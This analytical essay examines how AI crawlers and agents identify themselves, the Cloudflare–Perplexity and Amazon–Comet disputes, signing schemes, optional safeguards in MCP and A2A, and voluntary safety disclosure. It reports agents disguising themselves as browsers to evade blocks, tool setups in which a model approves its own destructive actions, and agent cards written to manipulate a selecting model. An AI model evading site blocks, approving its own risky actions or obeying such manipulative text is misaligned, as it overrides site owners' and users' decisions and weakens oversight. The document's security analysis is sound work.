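An owner can enforce a ban with a firewall, which refuses requests from particular bots. But the simplest firewall rule also relies on the name a bot gives, so it stops a crawler only if the crawler identifies itself. Suppose 30% of sites refuse a crawler under its own name, while detection software catches 10% of crawlers that pose as browsers. The crawler reaches 70% of sites under its own name and 90% in disguise. Unless getting caught has other drawbacks, the crawler does better to identify itself only if sites catch more than 30% of disguised crawlers.

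Websites often give worse treatment to crawlers that identify themselves than to those that don't, which encourages the crawlers that most want access to stop identifying themselves. With SPF and HTTPS, receivers eventually gave worse treatment to the senders and sites that had not adopted the protocol.

Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, of doing this. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes complaints from customers who had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, but still found their content in its answers. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all bots from them. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, it answered with details from their pages.

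Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a program posing as Chrome on a Mac sent requests instead. These requests came from internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses changed when a site blocked them. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one. If Cloudflare is right that the disguised crawler was Perplexity's, it sent between a ninth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests.

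Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that it should not count as a crawler because it acts as the user's assistant, fetching a page only when the user's question requires it.

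The reply casts doubt on Cloudflare's claim about the millions of requests, because Cloudflare identified them with machine learning and network signals that outsiders could not check. It is a much weaker answer to the test with new domains. Nobody else had a reason to visit those sites, so something must have fetched the pages for Perplexity, whether or not a contractor ran the browser. An agent can also act for a user without disguising itself. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which also fetches pages for users, read robots.txt and stopped. It stopped again when Cloudflare lifted the ban and showed a block page instead.

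Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits from publicity about disguised ones. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, a penalty for being exposed that the simple calculation above leaves out. It also said that its software had recognised all the disguised traffic it observed as bot traffic. If so, the disguise would have worked mainly against sites that relied on the names bots give themselves.

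### Comet in the Amazon store

A browsing agent can be harder to recognise than a crawler because it may work inside its user's browser. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon, and it uses the user's login.

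In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) wrote that Comet had passed itself off as Google Chrome and that Amazon requires all AI agents in its store to act openly. Amazon had already tried to block the assistant. It sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the block within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

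Amazon argues that a company offering to buy things for customers from another business should operate openly and accept that business's decision on whether to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. Perplexity answers that an assistant has the same permissions as the user who directs it and so doesn't need to identify itself separately, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*.

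TechCrunch pointed out that Comet could identify itself, but that Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, might then block it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the store. Perplexity then declined to use a user agent that would have let Amazon recognise Comet and block it.

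The blog Educated Guesswork separates three complaints in Amazon's lawsuit: that security flaws in Comet endanger customers, that customers miss out on Amazon's personalised shopping experience, and that Comet presents itself as Chrome. A label identifying the assistant would settle only the last complaint, because an assistant that identified itself on every page could still be vulnerable to attack.

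In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon suspended the order and threw it out on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges regarded the assistant as a tool the customer used to access Amazon's computers (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). They also said that a ban would impair consumer choice (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

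The ruling depends on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so it doesn't give agents a general right to stay anonymous. The judges also noted that Amazon could still enforce its own terms of service, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

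Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently recognised it anyway, so an agent that does not identify itself can still be blocked.

### Reasons to stay silent

Some honest agents have good reasons not to announce themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, supported Perplexity in court together with Mozilla and three other organisations. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that if websites could use anti-hacking law against software they dislike, they could forbid password managers, or the screen readers that blind people rely on. Disclosure burdens agents less than a ban would, but it can make a ban possible. It can also reduce privacy, since a visitor who had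 to declare a screen reader would reveal a probable disability.

Research can also depend on programs not identifying themselves. ProPublica journalists used a program that simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Edelman, who also studied privacy seals, worked with two colleagues to send booking requests to Airbnb hosts using automated browsers. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. If these programs had identified themselves, the companies could have shown them different results or blocked them.

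EFF's third concern is competition. Rufus provides information only about products that Amazon sells, while an independent agent can compare prices across shops. The brief cites an estimate that weakening price comparison services for flights let some airlines raise fares, sometimes by more than 20%, costing consumers $7.3 billion a year. This concern is strongest for dominant sites, because if a small shop turns an agent away, the agent's user can easily buy elsewhere.

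These reasons are strongest for an agent that does a task one person could have done by hand. They are weaker for a crawler that copies millions of pages for its operator, because the site pays to serve those pages and gets no customer in return. Still, they mean that a visitor's failure to identify itself is poor evidence of bad intent.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Anyone can fake a user agent, just as anyone can write a bank's address in the From line of an email. Some operators publish the internet addresses of their bots so that sites can check them, but this doesn't work for an agent on a customer's computer, which has the customer's address. An IETF working group is developing a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. It works much like a DKIM signature on an email:

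1. The operator, say `shopper.example`, creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one secret.
2. It publishes the other key in a directory at a fixed location on its own domain.
3. When the agent requests a page, it adds the location of the directory, an expiry time and a signature that it makes with the secret key. The signature covers these details and the domain of the site it is visiting.
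4. The site looks up the published key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
5. If the check succeeds, the site applies its own policy for `shopper.example`, which may be to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

Because the signature covers the site's domain, a dishonest site that receives a signed request can't reuse it to pose as `shopper.example` elsewhere.

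OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in August 2025, and Cloudflare accepts signatures as one way for a bot to identify itself. Two months later, Amazon's cloud division announced that agents using its hosted browser could also sign their requests, which it said would help them face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. That is a sensible incentive for agents to identify themselves. Cloudflare's report gives no figure for how much bot traffic is signed.

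Even if every honest bot adopts the standard, a site can't refuse all unsigned requests, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. Sites therefore rely on other checks for unsigned requests. Cloudflare's customers can block a suspected bot or show it a challenge that lets a real person continue. The disguised traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity failed these challenges.

If an operator signs all its requests, a site can still refuse unsigned requests sent in its name, just as mail servers can refuse emails that forge a bank's address when the bank has a strict DMARC policy.

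Like a DKIM signature, a signed request proves who the operator is but not that it behaves well. A company could sign every request and still ignore robots.txt. A customer of an honest operator might use its signed shopping agent to buy up concert tickets for resale. A dishonest operator can also register a new domain for a few dollars and sign under that, as spammers do.

Signing doesn't stop sites from penalizing agents that identify themselves either. A shop that wants to exclude rival agents can do so more accurately if they sign. Operators that expect sites to admit their agents therefore have more reason to adopt Web Bot Auth than those that expect to be refused, whether or not the refusal is fair.

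### What a label does to those without one

Labels on some members of a group can also change how people judge the others. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one experiment, about 1,500 people saw a mixture of true and false headlines and indicated which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, another saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a third also saw some true headlines marked as true. The table shows how often they would have shared the false ones:

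| Labels in use | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings and "true" marks | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that had them, but made people more willing to share false headlines that had none. Readers seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong. This is partly reasonable. If 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 20 of the false ones, only 30 of the remaining 80 are false. An unmarked headline is then more likely to be true than before, but readers also trust the 30 false ones more.

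On these figures, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if more than about 32% of those headlines carry one: (36.2 − 29.8) / (36.2 − 16.1) ≈ 32%. The true threshold may be lower, because people would probably infer less from a missing warning if warnings were rare.

The effect disappeared when true headlines could carry a mark too, because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign that a headline had passed a check. This is a reason to mark verified AI agents as well as known bad ones. A directory that only flagged malicious tools could make its unexamined tools look safer than they are. However, the experiment tested people reading headlines, and a program that screens agents might not draw the same inference.

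Labels can also hurt the honest parties that use them. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if the headline was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect. A publisher that discloses its use of AI can thus lose readers to one that uses AI just as much but doesn't disclose it.

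## MCP and A2A: security features that agents and servers may leave out

AI agents mostly connect to tools through MCP and can hand work to one another through A2A, which Google released in April 2025. Both protocols include safeguards, but most are optional.

Under MCP, the user works in an application, the client, which runs the AI model. A tool call has four steps:

1. The client connects to a server, on the user's own machine or elsewhere, and receives a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs, and may have safety annotations.
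2. The model reads the list and chooses a tool.
3. The client asks the user for approval or forwards the call at once.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

Under A2A, an agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file usually hosted at a fixed address on the operator's domain. The card describes the agent's skills and gives the address where it accepts tasks. Another agent reads the card and decides whether to send a task, often without any human seeing the card.

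### What the protocols leave optional

An A2A card has 14 fields, of which 8 are required, according to *We Have All the Cards*. The required fields cover what the agent does and how to reach it, while the publisher's name, the login methods and the signature are optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that A2A advises clients to verify a signature if there is one, but that an unsigned card still conforms to the protocol.

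In MCP, authorisation is how a remote server checks that a client may use it. The current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make it optional, but a server that supports it must meet many requirements, such as refusing expired credentials.

| Safeguard | Status | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP: authorisation | Optional | Anyone who can reach the server can call its tools, unless it has another check |
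| MCP: safety annotations on a tool | Optional | The client should assume that the tool may be destructive |
| MCP: the user's approval of a call | Recommended | The call goes ahead |
| MCP: passing a server's question on to the user | Optional for the client | The server's developer decides whether to proceed or refuse |
| A2A: signature on the card | Optional | The card is still valid |
| A2A: login for agents that send tasks | Optional | Any agent can send a task |

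An attacker who replaces a signed card can therefore leave out the signature, just as an email forger can leave out a DKIM signature. The software reading the card can detect this only if it already has a record that this publisher signs its cards.

One small MCP check avoids this weakness. When a user logs in, the login server's response to the client may include the server's name, which lets the client detect a response from the wrong server. If the login server has announced that it always includes its name, MCP requires the client to reject a response without it. Otherwise, the client accepts the response. As with a strict DMARC policy, the announcement lets the client reject unnamed responses from one server without refusing them from all the others. A future version of MCP will probably require every login server to include its name.

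### Who asks the user

The most important safeguard for a tool that deletes files is the user's approval, and MCP divides responsibility for getting it between the client and the server. The client can ask the user before it forwards a call. The server can also send a question for the client to show the user, but only if the client supports this. The server can't detect whether the client has already asked.

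Developers of MCP clients and servers often leave it to each other to confirm destructive tool calls. Yao and colleagues found a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yet 16 of the 25 open-source applications in their study have no approval step by default. They estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in the official registry have no server-side confirmation either.

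Even servers that ask the user before a destructive action can usually go ahead without an answer. In a sample of 1,000 code repositories, Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default. When the client can't pass the question on, only 38 of them refuse to run. Another 30 run anyway, and the other 100 run if the AI model sets a confirmation flag, so the model approves its own action.

Annotations rarely help. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 applications and developer kits, because some ask for approval regardless and the others ignore the mark. A completed annotation is also poor evidence that a developer thought about the risk. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the "destructive" field has no meaning for a tool marked as read-only, yet 52.8% of the tools they counted were marked as read-only and also had the "destructive" field filled in. Excluding the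 largest publisher, the share was 26%.

MCP's cautious default for tools without annotations has little effect in practice. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, clients vary in how strictly they follow this default, and most treat installing a server as sufficient proof that the user trusts it. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026. The maintainers want each proposal to explain how the new annotation would change a client's behavior.

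### How many servers require a login

Authorisation requires the client to prove to the server that it is allowed access. This protects the server's data and its users' accounts, but it doesn't help the client check whether the server is trustworthy.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.6% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.5% used OAuth, the standard that MCP's authorisation rules build on. OAuth lets users give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password.

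Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 380 of 414 servers tested in July 2026 (92%) lacked OAuth, though many of them used keys or tokens instead. In the 21 July scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. The 92% figure is also probably too high for servers in general, because Padilla did not test those that answered the first contact with an authentication error.

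Some servers, such as a public weather service, may not need a login. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal server that gave access to more than 5,000 customer records because the operator had left out authentication by mistake.

Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers were unreachable three days later. A client that wants to judge servers by their track record will therefore often find little history to use.

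Public agent cards are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* describes a probe of 36.1 million domains that found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The probe probably missed agents on subdomains and in private company directories. The study gives no count of signed cards, so it can't show how common signing is.

### The cost of adding security late

Bucknall and colleagues argue that these gaps will become harder to close as the protocols spread. Some obstacles are practical, since new security measures cost money, can slow connections and must not break older software. Others are economic, including the bootstrapping problem and competition from the insecure version that people already use. Their example is IPv6, an internet addressing system that became a standard in 1998 but still serves only about half of internet users.

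The problem of older software has already affected how MCP registers clients. Before a client can send a user to a login page, it needs an identifier that the login server accepts. Developers can't arrange this by hand for every server an AI application might connect to, so in March 2025 MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client registers itself automatically and provides the address where the login server should send the user's access code.

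Some login servers let anyone register any return address. An attacker can register its own address, send a user to the genuine login page and receive the code the server issues when the user approves. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in dynamic registration on 96.6% of the 119 servers they tested.

That percentage comes from only some of the servers with authorisation. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and the researchers chose their test servers from these because the others would have required registration by hand. Most of the 1,118 were then excluded, for example because they were duplicates, did not work or admitted only a company's own staff. The result still reflects badly on dynamic registration, but it doesn't cover the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it.

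In November 2025 MCP changed its preferred method for identifying clients. Under the new method, a client's identifier is a web address where the login server finds a file with the client's name and permitted return addresses. An attacker can publish such a file too, but only on a domain they control, which makes it harder to pose as someone else's application.

The current version of MCP deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for login servers that don't support the new method. For clients, the specification's order of preference is details registered in advance, then the new method, then dynamic registration as a fallback. An attacker can ignore this order and use dynamic registration for as long as a login server offers it. If the operator switches it off, clients that have not upgraded can no longer register, so the decision to switch it off also depends on the adoption threshold.

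In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official developer kits pass the command that starts a local server to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the client's configuration may therefore be able to run any program. One proposed fix was to let clients start only verified servers, but this would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that MCP treats the configuration as trusted, so the application's developer is responsible for protecting it.

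The official MCP registry has also postponed two measures to later versions: scanning servers' source code and countering manipulated tool descriptions.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that it already has one. They also note that many weaknesses lie in the AI models themselves and have no robust technical solution yet. For those weaknesses, there is no finished safeguard to adopt.

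### Authentic cards with misleading text

Like a crawler's signature under Web Bot Auth, a valid signature on an agent card proves who is responsible for it. But the card's text goes directly into the AI model that chooses an agent, so the publisher can write that text to influence the choice.

*We Have All the Cards* reproduces a real card for a cryptocurrency agent named Einstein, with the claim that, among tools of its kind, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A signature on this card could be valid, since the publisher did write that sentence.

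Two people independently labelled every card by its text and agreed on 97% of them. After discussing the rest, they judged 282 of the 310 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. These labels do not cover how the agents behave once they receive a task.

The same study tested a system that screens cards before an agent acts on them. It checks that a card has the compulsory fields, searches for warning signs such as hidden characters, and then gives the text to a separate AI model that has no tools or memory. If a card manages to manipulate this model, the model can't take any action on the card's behalf. The table shows how four of the nine models tested in this role judged the real cards:

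| AI model | Suspicious or malicious cards caught | Benign cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 did better when the researchers planted manipulations in 60 benign cards. It caught 97% of the 600 altered versions and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, but with so few originals, the true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher.

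On the real cards, 14 of GPT-5.5's 39 warnings were false. At the same error rates, that share would rise to about five in six if only 1% of cards were untrustworthy. An agent that refused every flagged card would then mostly turn away honest agents, so it would do better to send flagged cards to a person or a stricter check.

Screening the text also can't reveal what a publisher will do later. The unofficial Postmark server, for example, began copying users' emails only after 15 versions. A signature might have made it clearer that the software didn't come from Postmark, but users may have known that already, and the developer could have signed the harmful version as easily as the earlier ones. Accurate annotations wouldn't have helped either, because an email tool is supposed to contact outside systems.

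A client that keeps trusting a server because the user once installed it is especially exposed to a malicious update. It could keep the version that the user approved and review each update before running it, although a reviewer can miss hidden code. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends technical limits wherever a user needs a guarantee, such as network controls that stop a tool from sending data out. A rule that let the Postmark server contact only Postmark's own systems might not have been enough, because the server could have sent the copies through those systems as ordinary email.

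### A proposed safety file for websites

Websites can mislead agents in the same way, because an agent may treat text on a page as instructions. *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes a file, modelled on robots.txt, in which a site describes how safe it is for agents. Fane submitted this draft to the IETF as an individual in July 2026. It is not a standard, and it will expire on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

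The file has six fields, all optional. Three are yes-or-no claims that the content is safe for agents, that the site protects its pages against hidden instructions, and that it shows agents the same pages as people. The others give a security contact, a link to an outside verification record, and the date of the last verification.

An agent that can't find or read the file must act as though the site has made no declaration, and it must not guess the value of a missing field. MCP's default for tools without annotations is much more cautious.

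The format allows a hostile site to make all three claims falsely. Fane limits the damage by forbidding agents to treat the claims as proof or to lower their defences solely because of them. This rule is sensible, but it gives an honest site little reason to publish the claims. The file's usefulness therefore depends mainly on the outside record. The agent has to confirm that the record concerns the right site and comes from a verifier it trusts, but the draft doesn't set up any such verifier.

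The claim about showing everyone the same pages is easier to test. An agent can fetch a page twice, once openly and once posing as a person's browser, and compare the results. A difference is strong evidence against the claim. But a site that detects the test could send the same page both times, and the agent has to disguise itself, which many site owners object to.

### How far the comparison with the internet holds

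Agent protocols have grown much faster than the internet did. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

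Bucknall and colleagues see this speed as a reason for urgency, because every new server makes a later change harder. But fast growth also shrinks the existing servers' share of the total. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. At that pace, servers added after 22 August would outnumber the older ones within about four months. A safer default in the developer kits could therefore reach most servers fairly quickly, even if nobody repaired the old ones. But two counts are too few to establish a trend, and developers may keep copying old code.

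The comparison with email and the web is most encouraging where a few clients are large enough to act as gatekeepers. Yao and colleagues calculated what different defaults would achieve by pairing each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 open-source applications. At present, 60.7% of these pairs have no enforced approval:

| Change | Pairs without enforced approval |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
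| Every client passes on servers' questions | 56.7% |
| Every client asks unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% |

Changing the clients' default would thus do far more than waiting for servers to request approval. It would also give honest developers a reason to annotate harmless tools, since their users would otherwise have to approve every call. The same incentive would tempt other developers to mark destructive tools as safe, and the remaining 5.4% consists of tools already marked this way. Users would also see many more approval requests. For tools that the researchers' software flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which someone has to approve the call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

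Some large clients already require approval. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share of pairs without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. A drop that large implies that the seven enforce approval in almost every case, at least according to their documentation. The study gives every application equal weight, so people who mostly use these seven are better protected than the overall figure suggests.

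The power to change the protocols is also concentrated. The Agentic AI Foundation has managed MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, appoint all but one member of its board. Bucknall and colleagues worry about the legitimacy of this arrangement but acknowledge that it could help a security feature spread from the top down. They think the measures that spread HTTPS could have counterparts here, such as free automatic scanning of servers and purchasing rules that require verified servers. But such rules would first need a definition of verification, which the specification doesn't yet provide for many important security features.

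The comparison is weakest for the AI models that read the descriptions. People's susceptibility to phishing changes little from year to year, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, but developers replace models every few months. In the agent card study, the best model caught 92% of the manipulations and the worst caught 26%, given the same instructions and the same 260 artificial cards. A client can therefore become safer or more vulnerable when its developer changes the model, even if no server or protocol has changed. A better model could protect users from misleading descriptions without any server adopting a security feature, but the client's developer would have to repeat the security tests after every change of model.

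## Whether voluntary agent standards select honest agents

Developers of AI agents can publish safety metadata about the whole product: what they tested, who checked the results and what has gone wrong. Much of this disclosure is voluntary. It is fairly easy to count the developers that publish it, but much harder to find out whether they also build the safer agents.

### What the leading agents disclose

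In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, be able to change things outside the conversation, and handle varied work from loosely worded instructions. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills, and it needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve chat assistants, five browser agents and thirteen business platforms qualified.

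Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites and published papers. Each researcher handled certain fields across all the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| What the public could find | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
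| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's tests and risks. The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers report on the underlying language model but disclose little about the agent built on it. An agent's tools, memory and permissions also determine what it does, so a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page when it runs as an agent.

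Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were empty. Business platforms had the highest share of empty entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

An empty field means that the researchers found nothing, though the information may still exist. A business platform might show its test results to customers privately. HubSpot, for example, had an outside company try to break into its Breeze agents, but it published neither the methods nor the results.

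The Index also can't show whether agents with more disclosure are safer, because Staufer and colleagues did not test how any of the agents behave. Their list of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns isn't enough to tell. Apparently two of the four agents with system cards are on it (Claude Code and ChatGPT), compared with six of the other 26. If the eight were picked at random, at least two of the four would be on the list about 28% of the time. Popular products also attract more attackers and security researchers. And since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote all four cards, even a clear difference might reflect these companies' resources.

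### Why silence should mark the worst agents

Economic theory suggests that users can learn something about an agent when it doesn't disclose its safety. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if disclosure is free and verifiable, nearly everyone will disclose. Suppose agents have five levels of safety, from 1 to 5, all equally common. Users value each agent at the level they expect it to have. An agent can publish its true level for free and can't publish a false one.

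1. If every agent is silent, users value each at the average, 3. Agents at levels 4 and 5 gain by disclosing.
2. The silent agents are now those at levels 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so agents at level 3 disclose too.
3. The average of the rest is 1.5, so agents at level 2 disclose.
4. Only agents at level 1 are still silent, and users can infer their level from their silence.

If users can't verify what agents disclose, the quality of the agents on offer can fall. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies George Akerlof's argument about used cars to directories of MCP servers and A2A agents. In its example, an agent reviewing a contract needs help with the indemnification clauses, which say who must compensate whom, and finds another agent that advertises this skill. The second agent runs on a cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which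 party owes what. Asking that agent how good it is would be useless. If users can't tell good agents from bad, they pay only for average quality, so the best agents withdraw, the average falls and the next best follow. Signing the agent's card would not prevent this.

Partial verification may leave a similar gap. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some poor AI systems are as accurate as the good ones but worse in another respect, so a badge for accuracy can't distinguish them.

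Even with perfect verification, unravelling can stop early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose it costs 1.2 in the example above. Agents at level 5 disclose, and then those at level 4 do too, because they gain 1.5 over the average of 2.5 for the remaining four levels. But an agent at level 3 would gain only 1 over the average of 2 for levels 1 to 3, so it stays silent, and a silent agent may therefore be mediocre and not terrible.

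Silence also becomes harder to interpret when some agents have nothing to disclose. If half the agents at every level have never been tested, a user can't tell them from agents that are hiding bad results. Tested agents at levels 1 and 2 then keep quiet, and the average level of silent agents is about 2.6, not far below the overall average of 3.

Finally, users have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average, and senders who expected more lenient reactions withheld more. In the example with free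 disclosure, if users valued silent agents at 2.2 instead of 1.5, an agent at level 2 would do better to say nothing.

### Why agent developers can stay silent

In the Index, 25 of 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, so unravelling has not happened. As with missing MCP annotations, non-disclosure is so common that it is weak evidence about any one agent. Learning that an agent has not disclosed results can raise the probability that it is unsafe by a factor of at most 1.2 (30/25).

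Several of the conditions for unravelling seem to fail. Testing an agent with its tools costs more than quoting the results for its language model. On a platform like HubSpot's, the customer configures the agent, so the developer can't test every version in advance. If a developer publishes no results, an outsider can't tell whether it ran no tests or disliked the results. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three agents, so readers usually have to take the developer's word for any results it publishes.

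Customers may also not reward safety information enough. Developers have published capability results for nine agents, often without any safety evaluation, which suggests that they disclose test results when they expect these to attract buyers. Staufer and colleagues call this imbalance a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but are selective about the evidence. However, the Index doesn't measure what customers want, and some developers may have found capability benchmarks easier to run.

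### When imitators gain more than honest agents

The unravelling argument assumes that agents cannot lie. Suppose instead that they can, and that a label is worth B to any agent that carries it. An honest agent pays 6 to adopt the standard, mostly for changing its conduct to comply. An imitator pays 1 for the paperwork and changes nothing. An audit catches an imitator with probability q, and a caught imitator pays a penalty of 20. For simplicity, suppose that an imitator keeps the benefit of the label until it is caught and that honest agents always pass the audit.

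An honest agent adopts the standard if B is greater than 6. An imitator adopts it if B is greater than its expected loss from faking, which is 1 + 20q.

| Benefit B | Chance of being caught q | Honest agent's gain | Imitator's gain | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 9 | Both |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | Only honest agents |
| 3 | 0.05 | −3 | 1 | Only imitators |

In the last row, a receiver should avoid every agent with the label, because the benefit is too small to justify good conduct but large enough to justify paperwork and a slight risk. Weak checks contributed to the poor records of TRUSTe's seal and Responsible Care in much the same way, though both schemes also had other problems.

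The costs to honest agents and imitators are equal when audits catch 25% of imitators (q = 0.25). If audits catch fewer, any benefit that attracts honest agents also attracts imitators, and some smaller benefits attract only imitators. If audits catch more, some benefits attract only honest agents. At q = 0.5, these are the benefits between 6 and 11. Raising the benefit from 10 to 12 would attract imitators too, so a scheme that becomes more valuable also needs better audits.

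*Delegation Rights* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. If the net gain from certification always rises with an agent's quality, only agents above some quality cutoff get certified. That condition holds when compliance costs less for better agents and the standard tracks real risks. It fails in the last row of the table, where faking compliance costs less than complying. The paper also warns that a needlessly expensive or opaque standard can become a barrier to entry, and recommends published criteria and a right of appeal.

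Audit errors matter for the same reason. If an audit wrongly fails and fines a fifth of honest agents, each honest agent's expected loss is 4, which cancels its gain when the benefit is 10. An AI agent can respond differently each time it gets the same request, so one bad test run is a poor reason for a heavy penalty.

#### Agents that are already safe

An agent that already meets the standard doesn't have to change its conduct. Documenting what it does reduces its payoff by 1, the same as for an imitator, but it loses nothing if audited. With B = 3 and q = 0.05, it gains 2 and an imitator gains 1, so both adopt. An already safe agent gains more from the label than an imitator whenever q is above zero.

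This doesn't rule out adverse selection. Suppose there are 40 imitators and 60 honest agents, 30 of which already meet the standard. At the same values of B and q, all the imitators carry the label, but only half of the honest agents do. If audits caught 15% of imitators, faking would cost 4, more than the benefit of 3, and only the 30 honest agents that already meet the standard would carry the label.

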